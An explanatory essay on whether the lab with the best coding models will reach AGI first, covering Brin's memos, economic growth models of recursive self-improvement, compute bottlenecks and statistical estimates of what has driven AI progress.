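# Does a lead in coding models decide which lab reaches artificial general intelligence first?

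## The claim and the steps it depends on

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. The language models behind their chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also write software, and some of the people who run these companies think this skill will decide which lab reaches AGI first. AI is largely software, so a model that programs well can help build its successor, and the successor can help more. By this reasoning, the lab that starts with the best coding model should widen its lead over the others.

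In a February 2025 memo to the staff who build Gemini, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote that "Code matters most" because "AGI will happen with takeoff, when the AI improves itself". The New York Times first reported the memo, and The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed it in full. Brin expected the AI to need a lot of human help at first, so he saw the models' coding performance as the thing to work on now. He added that the models had to work on Google's own code, and that its staff should use their own AI to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world. Much of the rest of the memo is about working hours, office attendance and internal tools. Three months later he told a conference audience that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI", as VentureBeat's *At Google I/O, Sergey Brin makes surprise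 appearance* reported.

By April 2026 Brin thought Google was behind. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on a second memo and on a new team at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. According to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, the team was to improve Gemini at long programming tasks such as writing new software from scratch, partly because Google's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better. Brin wrote that to win "the final sprint", "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution" and make the models the "primary developers" of code. The Verge's *Sergey Brin said Google needs to catch up to Anthropic* also quotes him as writing that every Gemini engineer "must be forced to use internal agents" for complex work. Google wanted a better product for programmers, but the end goal was AI that can improve itself,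 according to The Information's account, which TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* repeats. According to that account, a strong coding agent, combined with AI that solves mathematical problems and runs experiments, might one day do the work of AI researchers on a large scale.

Neither memo gives a reason to think rivals would be unable to follow. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came closer to giving one in January 2025. He wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that, because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, it was at least possible that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". But he was writing about the United States and China, as the longer quotation in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO says limiting China's access to AI chips is existentially important* shows. His case rested on export controls, which a government can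 use to keep chips from another country. An American company has no similar power over its American rivals.

### Terms, and how a lab makes a model

The industry has no agreed definition of AGI, as Li, in *Sergey Brin says ‘final race to A.G.I. is afoot’*, points out, and the choice of definition affects the claim a good deal. In an interview of June 2026, which Search Engine Journal's *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* transcribes in part, Brin said that he thinks of AGI as AI that "can actually improve itself". He granted that other people, who mean an AI able to do anything a person can do, are probably "more correct". On Brin's own definition much of the claim holds by stipulation: the first lab whose models improve themselves has AGI at that moment, whatever else those models cannot do. On the definition given at the start there is a gap between the two, and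 someone has to show that self-improvement would cross it. (That definition covers intellectual work only. Brin's wider one takes in the physical world, and so robots.)

A coding model is a language model that is good at writing software. A coding agent is such a model with tools that let it run, test and revise code by itself. In the September 2025 Interconnects essay *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert traces progress from models that completed single functions in about 2021 to agents that built small projects in 2025. He also compared several agents that can all run on the same Claude model and found that they differed greatly in quality, so some of what looks like a lead in models is a lead in the software around them.

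Work on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design or a better mix of training data. Engineers turn each idea into code and try it on a small model, where a failure wastes little computing power. They repeat whatever worked at larger sizes, because a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Brin asked for this approach in the 2025 memo, with many quick experiments first and then larger ones to see whether the advantage grows. He warned that teams working only at large scale drift into making minor tweaks and fitting their models to the tests. Meanwhile, other staff collect, filter and generate training data. The lab then combines the changes that held up in one large training run, which can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, reason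 and use tools. Finally, the lab tests the model's ability and safety and uses the results to come up with its next ideas.

Nearly every stage of this involves code. Engineers write the experiments, the programs that clean the data, the system that keeps the chips working together and the tests at the end. This work, from the idea to the finished experiment, is usually called implementation. It excludes choosing which experiments are worth doing and reading their results, a skill that researchers call taste. It also excludes research compute, the computing power that a lab uses for experiments rather than for serving customers or the final training run. Even faultless code has to wait until chips are available to run it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw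 the computing infrastructure.

Much of the dispute depends on two more terms. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help more. Companies use the phrase differently. Some count any help that a model gives to its successor, while others count only a process that runs without people, according to the Associated Press article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* in the Los Angeles Times. A decisive lead is one that no rival can close before the leader reaches AGI. If two labs start level and one works 25 per cent faster, after two years it will have done work that would take the other thirty months, giving it a six-month lead. Whether that lead is decisive depends on how soon AGI arrives and how quickly the other lab can copy the leader's work.

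### The six steps

Between "our models write the best code" and "we get to AGI first" lie six steps.

1. Better coding models make a lab's engineers more productive. This has to be true of the lab's own work, in a private body of code that may look very unlike the public code from which most models learn. Google's does, and for that reason, The Decoder reports, the company has leaned more on models that it trains on internal code and cannot release. A lab's rank on public coding tests is thus an uncertain guide to what its own engineers gain. Its rivals may have something better in-house than anything they sell.

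2. More productive engineers speed up research, because implementation is what limits it. Much hangs on the word "limits". If implementation takes half the time of a typical project, and the rest goes on choosing the question, waiting for chips and reading the results, then agents that did all the programming in an instant would make the project twice as fast and no faster. If implementation takes nine tenths of the time, the same agents would make it ten times as fast. Past a certain point, the share of the work that is implementation matters more than any further improvement in the agents.

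3. Faster research raises capability even if the lab's compute grows no faster than before. Gains that come from better algorithms, data and training methods, and owe nothing to more computing power, go by the name of software progress. Brin guessed in May 2025, in an interview with Kantrowitz (2025), in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, that algorithms would probably matter more than compute. He pointed to simulations of bodies under gravity, where better methods had historically brought larger gains than faster chips. The doubt is whether AI research resembles that case. If a lab can find better algorithms only by running ever larger experiments, its software progress is tied to its compute after all.

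4. The gain compounds. A single speed-up, however welcome, yields a lead that widens at a steady rate. The claim needs more: each model has to shorten the road to the next one, which shortens it again. Working against this is the tendency of easy improvements to come first, so that each further one costs more effort. Economists have built growth models of the contest between these two forces.

5. What improves is general ability, and not only skill at code. Brin's ground for optimism is transfer: training a model for coding can help its mathematical reasoning and the other way round, he said in the June 2026 interview (*Where Frontier AI Is Headed* (2026) has the transcript). Code also makes convenient training material, since a program either works or does not, a point that Fast Company Middle East makes in explaining why labs prize it. That convenience is a reason for caution too. Much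 intellectual work has no quick check of this kind, and a loop that feeds on checkable problems could leave a model weak at everything else.

6. Rivals cannot catch up in time. They have several ways to try. They can rent the leader's model, train their own on its outputs, hire its staff or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In a forum discussion, Whitfill, in *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, participants asked how a leader would stop its best model from helping competitors, and suggested that it could keep the model in-house or ration outside use. Either course has a price, because the customers it turns away help to pay for the chips. Google, which Brin thought behind in April 2026, announced a new frontier model for coding that September (Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*), and how far that closed the gap is a matter for the record of past leads.

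Each step depends on the one before it, so if any step fails, the argument fails, though the lab keeps what it has gained so far. If engineers become more productive but research does not speed up, the lab saves wages and ships products sooner. If research speeds up without compounding, the lab is some months ahead, and a rival with more chips may catch up. If general ability does not follow, the lab has the best coding model but must still develop the other abilities AGI requires by other means, in competition with everyone else. If rivals can copy quickly, even a compounding gain spreads to them before it can decide the race. These gains are still useful, since coding tools earn money now and money buys compute, but in each case something other than the coding lead determines which lab reaches AGI first.

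If each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the whole chain has about a 26 per cent chance. At 90 per cent per step, it has about a 53 per cent chance. The true probability is higher than these calculations suggest because the steps are not independent. For example, a strongly compounding gain would also make it harder for rivals to catch up. The steps are also matters of degree, so a very large gain in productivity can make up for a research process that only partly depends on implementation. Even with these qualifications, a reader can think each step is likely and still reasonably doubt the conclusion.

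### The opposing view

People who reject the claim can accept everything above about how a lab makes a model, but they see compute and data as the bottleneck. Compute limits the number and size of the experiments a lab can run, and good data is scarce. On this view, progress comes from many separate findings, few of them decisive alone. Amodei described the field in much the same way in a passage of his 2025 essay that Willison excerpts in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that people are "constantly coming up with ideas, large and small", from changes in a model's architecture to ways of running it more efficiently on the same hardware.

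A rival with enough money can get most of these ingredients. It can buy chips and data. Findings spread through papers and through researchers who change labs. Lilian Weng, for example, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left it in 2026 to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, Axios reported. Rivals can also buy access to coding models, because the labs that build them earn part of their revenue by selling it. So one can believe that AI is speeding up research a great deal and still deny that it widens the gap between labs, because a tool that every lab can rent speeds up all of them.

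A coding lead may even result from an advantage in compute. Two people who knew about Gemini's development told Reuters that limited computing capacity, along with quarrels among project leaders, had left fewer resources for coding at Google (Cai, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). If that account is right, limited compute helped cause the coding gap that Brin was anxious to close.

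The claim's defenders can answer that agents might take over the work of testing hundreds of modest ideas, and that a lab collecting small findings faster than its rivals can learn of them would pull ahead without any single great discovery. How much better coding would help depends on what limits the agents' work. It would help enormously if the limit is the labour of writing experiments, but much less if the limit is chips to run them on or judgement about which to run.

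Few people in the industry fully accept either view. Brin is the most explicit advocate of the claim. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both say that AI has begun to accelerate its own development, and Anthropic expects that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios. On the other side, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, told Kantrowitz that AGI may need "one or two more new breakthroughs" as well as scale. The commentator Alberto argues in *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* that Hassabis never believed in automating research with coding agents, though Alberto calls this informed speculation. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that for years researchers have used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that experiments in having models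 train new AI systems have brought minor improvements without big creative leaps. Anthropic has made statements that support each view. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a future in which Claude continuously improves Claude, but when Anthropic writes about competition with China, it calls compute "the most important ingredient" of a frontier model.

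## Economic models of AI that speeds up its own development

The idea that AI could speed up its own development dates back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

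*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI speeding up its own development does not by itself mean that progress will accelerate. The easy improvements tend to come first, so an AI that keeps getting better at research can still make slower and slower progress. Economists first built growth models of this pattern for industries where ideas become harder to find, and since about 2017 some have applied them to AI.

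### The feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider AI that does all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If progress accelerates under those conditions, they call it a software intelligence explosion. In their opening toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, and doubled efficiency lets the same chips run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If instead each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Mathematically, infinitely many of these doublings fit into eight months, though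 this could not happen in a real laboratory. Progress stays at a constant pace if each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

The general model has the same structure. Let A be the level of a lab's software and R its research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because ten researchers working side by side get less than ten times as much done as one. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the lab can hire them and buy chips for them. Once AI does it, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort from the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R turns the growth rate into a constant times A^(λ−β). This rises with A if λ is greater than β, that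 is, if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

The ratio r, called the returns to software research, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research, because the same two forces, growing effort and rising difficulty, also shaped past progress. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the two forces must have cancelled out, and r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made several such estimates, which Eth and Davidson collect. The central values are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson add an allowance for gains that these measures miss, which gives a range of 1 to 4. They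 then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast and their scenario holds it constant.

Even below the threshold, progress can be quick for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 37 per cent less time than the last, and the fifth takes under five days.

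Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden later tried to narrow the estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the 1.4 for image recognition and double it, because more efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper. They then raise the figure to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because compute for experiments no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will worsen before full automation arrives. Their range around this median is 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a probability of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the same probability at about 50 per cent.

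The estimate depends heavily on adjustments that are partly guesswork. For example, the initial doubling rests on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Because the later steps are roughly proportional, leaving out the doubling would lower the median from 1.2 to about 0.6, well within the range where progress fizzles out. An appendix repeats the calculation with efficiency gains alone and gets 1 to 2, but it leaves out the reductions for fixed hardware.

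To estimate the size of the explosion, Forethought imagines AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, which Forethought estimates would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It estimates that software could then improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits. More than three years of AI progress fit into less than one year in about 60 per cent of the simulations, and more than ten years do in about 20 per cent. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, including the contribution of growing compute. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

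All of these probabilities are conditional on AI that can do every part of AI research, so they don't measure the effect of having the best coding model, which can do only one part.

### What faster coding gives by itself

Suppose that coding takes up a share s of the time in a research project, and that agents make it k times faster. The rest of the project takes as long as before. The total time falls from 1 to (1−s) + s/k, so the project runs faster by a factor of

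1 / ((1−s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If s is 0.5 and k is 10, the project takes 0.55 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the limit of 1/(1−s), or 2, which the project would reach if coding were instant.

| Share of time that is coding | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding 20× faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
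| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 70% | 1.54 | 2.70 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 6.90 | 10.00 |

The columns for 10 and 20 can represent two rival labs. The lab whose agents speed up coding 20-fold has, by this measure, agents twice as good as those of the lab at 10-fold. It does research only 5 per cent faster than its rival if half of the work is coding, and 31 per cent faster if nine tenths of the work is coding. A big lead in coding can therefore produce only a small lead in research, and the research lead shrinks as both labs' agents improve.

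The same arithmetic weakens the feedback loop. Better software improves the agents and so raises k, but each further rise in k speeds up research by less. At s = 0.5 and k = 10, making the agents another 10 per cent faster speeds up research by less than 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern within the software itself, which they call a growth spurt. If the cost of training a model is the sum of the costs of two processes, and AI improves only one of them, efficiency rises quickly at first and then levels off because the cost of the other remains. Some components also have little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast.

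Still, the formula assumes a fixed project, and faster coding changes which projects are worth doing. Researchers might run checks that used to be too tedious, or rewrite slow programs so that the same chips get through more experiments. Eth and Davidson expect abundant AI labour to save compute by catching bugs before an experiment starts and ending runs once the important results are in. The formula holds constant the part of the work where these gains occur, so the real limit may be higher than 1/(1−s). On the other hand, programmers often write the next experiment while the last one is still running, in which case faster coding only lengthens the wait. And if every researcher in a lab launches more experiments, the queue for chips grows. The hours a lab spends on coding are therefore an imperfect guide to how much it would gain by eliminating them.

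### The compute objection

The queue for chips is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. To state it precisely, critics split research effort R into labour L and compute K and combine them with a formula that economists use for factories:

R = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs and R start at 1. The weight α is the importance of labour, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. (Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1−ρ).) At ρ = 0 the formula becomes L^α · K^(1−α), and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ approaches zero as L grows without limit, so with K still at 1, R can't exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ). With α at 0.5, unlimited labour speeds up research at most 4-fold if ρ = −0.5 and at most 32-fold if ρ = −0.2.

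A ceiling on R also ends acceleration. In the growth equation, R stops rising while A^(−β) continues to fall, so each improvement takes longer than the last. Epoch AI made this argument using an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which correspond to ceilings between roughly 2 and 100.

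In a reply published by Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He questions the evidence behind existing estimates. They come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply labour by thousands. Most are also short-run estimates, and ρ comes out closer to 0 over longer periods, when firms can reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Both points are fair, but the first makes ρ more uncertain without making it higher, and the second requires a lab to reorganise within the time of an explosion. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could do this in days or weeks, though they would still have to wait for experimental results to learn whether the new way of working is better.

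He also thinks the ceilings are too low. If trillions of superintelligent researchers joined a lab tomorrow, he would find a speed-up of less than 10-fold implausible and one of less than 30-fold hard to believe, because they could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale and optimise every part of the process. He infers ρ from this judgement about the speed limit, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

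He also argues that the estimates account for additional workers but not for more capable ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. This argument is strong for AI that equals the best researchers, but weaker for a lab whose advantage is in code, because faster implementation does not by itself lead to better choices of experiment.

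The most important reply is that research needs experiments, and needs chips only to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. The supply of experiments therefore rises with A, as labour does. In the formula, doubling both inputs doubles R whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling disappears.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that a fixed stock of chips allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This counts against the strictest version of the objection. But the number of researchers and the total amount of compute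 both rose steeply over the same years, and either could have hidden a bottleneck.

Cunningham and colleagues add a case in which cheaper small experiments would not help at all. Suppose capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is the compute used for training. Better algorithms then raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. If T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. As evidence, they cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that past algorithmic gains were concentrated at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for this finding. Researchers may have looked for algorithms suited to large scale because their compute was growing, and might have found others if it had not been. The two explanations lead to opposite forecasts for a lab with a fixed stock of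 chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate directly how well labour substitutes for compute in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

Davidson concludes that if ρ is between −0.2 and 0, compute will not hold back an explosion in its early stages. The formula only partly supports this. The table applies Forethought's 900-fold increase in labour, with compute fixed at 1 and α at 0.5. The last column shows Forethought's median r of 1.2, which assumes ρ = 0, reduced to account for how much less each further unit of labour adds.

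| ρ | Ceiling on research effort | Research effort with 900× labour | r at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 30 | 1.2 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 17 | 0.8 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 10 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 | 6 | 5 | 0.15 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 4 | 0.08 |

At ρ = −0.2 the lab gets a tenfold jump in research effort, but progress then slows because r is well below 1. It would keep accelerating only at the upper end of Forethought's range for r. The pace of progress may also rise less than research effort does. Davidson's note treats the two as equal, but with λ at 0.6, the median in the other Forethought paper, even the 32-fold ceiling on effort would make progress only 8 times as fast. All of this changes if better algorithms reduce the compute that informative experiments need, so the dispute depends more on whether they do than on the exact value of ρ. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective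 training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips, will increase 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

The Forethought models begin when AI can do all AI research. In a September 2026 paper, Tom Cunningham and colleagues give a test for labs as they are now, when people still do much of the work. Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. The researchers call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up even with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1: the return to research, the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms.

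The paper sets the return to research, which corresponds to r, at 1 because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Past models gained about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The loop therefore sustains itself if one additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

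The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear gain in productivity to a self-reported fourfold gain, or 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

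The calculation could be off in either direction. Nine per cent is an average over 16 points, and the gain probably came late. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. It would fall back to 9 per cent if the gain over those eight points was only twofold. The return to research is just as uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year once every stage of training is included. That estimate would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. But research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

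A coding lead that strengthens the loop is worth having even if the loop stays below the threshold for an explosion. With the paper's central numbers, a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency brings a little over half a per cent of extra research effort, which brings a further, smaller gain in efficiency, and so on. In the long run, this more than doubles the growth that a lab gets from its other inputs. But those inputs include chips, so a rival with faster-growing compute gets a larger benefit from the same loop.

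The model also formalizes the worry that a loop may improve only work that is easy to check. It separates the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. Only the narrow capabilities appear in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

### A race between two labs

Most of these models describe a single lab or the field as a whole. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what the models imply for a race. Suppose that without AI assistance, the leader would reach AGI in 24 months and its rival in 28. AI assistance then lets the leader work twice as fast and the rival one and a half times as fast.

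| | Leader arrives after | Rival arrives after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 24 months | 28 months | 4 months |
| 2× against 1.5× throughout | 12 months | 18.7 months | 6.7 months |
| Rival also reaches 2× after 4 months | 12 months | 15 months | 3 months |

If the difference in speed lasts, the lead widens from 4 months to 6.7. If the rival catches up in tools after 4 months, the lead ends up shorter than it would have been if neither lab had had any help, because both labs now cover the remaining distance faster. Each month the rival takes to catch up adds about a week to the final lead, which exceeds the original 4 months only if catching up takes longer than 8. If it takes exactly 8, the lead in time is still 4 months, but the gap in ability has grown. When the leader reaches AGI, the rival is 6 months of progress behind at the old pace, compared with 4 at the start.

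A coding lead can decide the race when the lab with the better tools starts out behind. Suppose that lab has 28 months of work left at the old pace but now works twice as fast, so it reaches AGI after 14 months. The other lab has 24 months of work left and works one and a half times as fast, so it gets there after 16. But if the other lab matches the tools after 4 months, it gets there after 13 and wins.

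The discussion so far has assumed that each lab progresses at a constant speed. In an intelligence explosion, a lab's speed depends on how good its own software already is. If two labs follow the same accelerating curve and neither gains anything from the other's work, a rival that starts four months behind stays four months behind, although the difference in ability on any given day may become enormous. An explosion alone therefore preserves the order of the labs, and it lengthens the delay only if better software speeds up the leader's progress more than the rival's.

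Improvements pass between labs, and *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this in a model based on epidemics. An outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other. Burtsev's version of the reproduction number compares how much an improvement boosts later research with how quickly that research becomes harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one AI model to the next. If labs learn from one another, the number can be above 1 for the whole field even when it is below 1 for each lab on its own.

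If two identical labs each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain a further 0.5 from the other's, the number for the pair is 1.2, so both accelerate. The gap between them depends on the difference, 0.2, and closes. In Burtsev's equations, such a lead grows only if a lab's gain from its own work exceeds its gain from the other's by more than 1, so two labs can draw level even if each is self-amplifying.

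Burtsev shows that a lab cannot amplify a gain faster than it can turn improvements into a new model, however much research it does. Forethought estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months. With cycles of that length and a reproduction number of 1.2, a small advantage takes at least 11 months to double, and the rival can spend that time copying. Shorter cycles would help the leader, and Eth and Davidson expect labs to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Adding retraining time to Davidson and Houlden's simulations hardly changed the results.

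The best-known picture of such a race is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in 2025. A fictional American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to win "twin arms races" against China and its domestic competitors. The other companies start three to nine months behind. According to a forum summary of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has automated most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress at ten times the normal pace. Yet China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches, according to the AI 2027 website. At ten times the normal pace, three months of research produces two and a half years of ordinary progress. OpenBrain's lead is therefore short in time but very large in ability, much as with two labs on the same curve.

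In the scenario's research supplement, as Forethought reports it, a superhuman coder speeds up software progress 5-fold and a superhuman AI researcher speeds it up 417-fold. By the share-of-time formula, even instant coding would give a 5-fold speed-up only if coding took up 80 per cent of research time. The forecast reaches the 5-fold figure by also counting smaller experiments, better choices among them and less wasted compute. The speed-up from the AI researcher, which can also decide what to try, is more than 80 times that from the coder.

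## Statistical studies of what has driven AI progress

The growth models leave open how well research labour can replace compute and whether better algorithms help without larger training runs. The answers affect what a lab gains from having the best coding model, and researchers have looked for them in data from the past decade. Labs publish little about their staff, chips and experiments, so these studies rely on small samples, public models and a fair amount of guesswork.

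### Labour and compute at four labs

Computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this change to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. Labs should have greatly increased compute per employee if it can readily replace researchers, but barely changed it if each researcher needs a fixed amount. As in the growth models, compute caps research only if the elasticity is below 1.

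The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a financial data company, and include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's accounts up to 2023 and OpenAI's from 2016 to 2018, and filled the gaps from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using, and training compute is Epoch AI's estimate for the models each lab released. For research compute, their only source was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every lab and year.

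They fit these data in two ways. In the baseline version, research depends on the number of researchers and total research compute. In the frontier version, it depends on the number of researchers and the number of experiments they can run at close to the size of the largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. If a lab's research compute and the compute used for each of its largest training runs both grow tenfold, it has ten times as much compute in the baseline version, but the number of experiments it can run in the frontier version stays the same.

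| Data used | Elasticity, baseline version | Elasticity, frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity below zero is impossible in theory, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The baseline version therefore implies that labour can easily replace compute, while the frontier version implies that it cannot replace frontier experiments at all. The results differ because the baseline version uses the price of compute and the frontier version uses the price of a frontier experiment. Labs spent a shrinking share of their research budgets on wages. In the baseline version, they spent a growing share on compute as it got cheaper, which implies that they were using it in place of labour. But the largest training runs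 grew so fast that the price of one frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the frontier version, labs therefore spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

The elasticity matters most to a lab with excellent coding agents and few chips. Suppose its agents give it ten times as much research labour as its rival, it has half as much research compute, and both labs train models of the same size. With equal weight on the two inputs, the constant-elasticity formula gives this lab about four times its rival's research effort at the baseline elasticity, but only half at an elasticity of zero.

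Better algorithms do not remove the compute bottleneck in the frontier version, which assumes, as Davidson's critics do, that informative experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu allow for smaller experiments by including a factor for how well a lab can predict large-scale results from them. A lab that can rely on runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. If this factor stays constant, it does not change their estimates. Agents that became better at such predictions would raise it, but this takes skill at designing and interpreting experiments more than skill at writing code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a review by researchers at universities and AI companies, calls the evidence on this bottleneck mixed and notes that researchers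 already extrapolate from very small experiments.

Neither elasticity estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of frontier experiments never varies in their data. They acknowledge that this could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and once it cancels, the estimate depends on whether labs with the same training compute employed fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. They did not, but growing labs have many reasons to hire. The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Such an error would not distort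 the elasticities if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it is.

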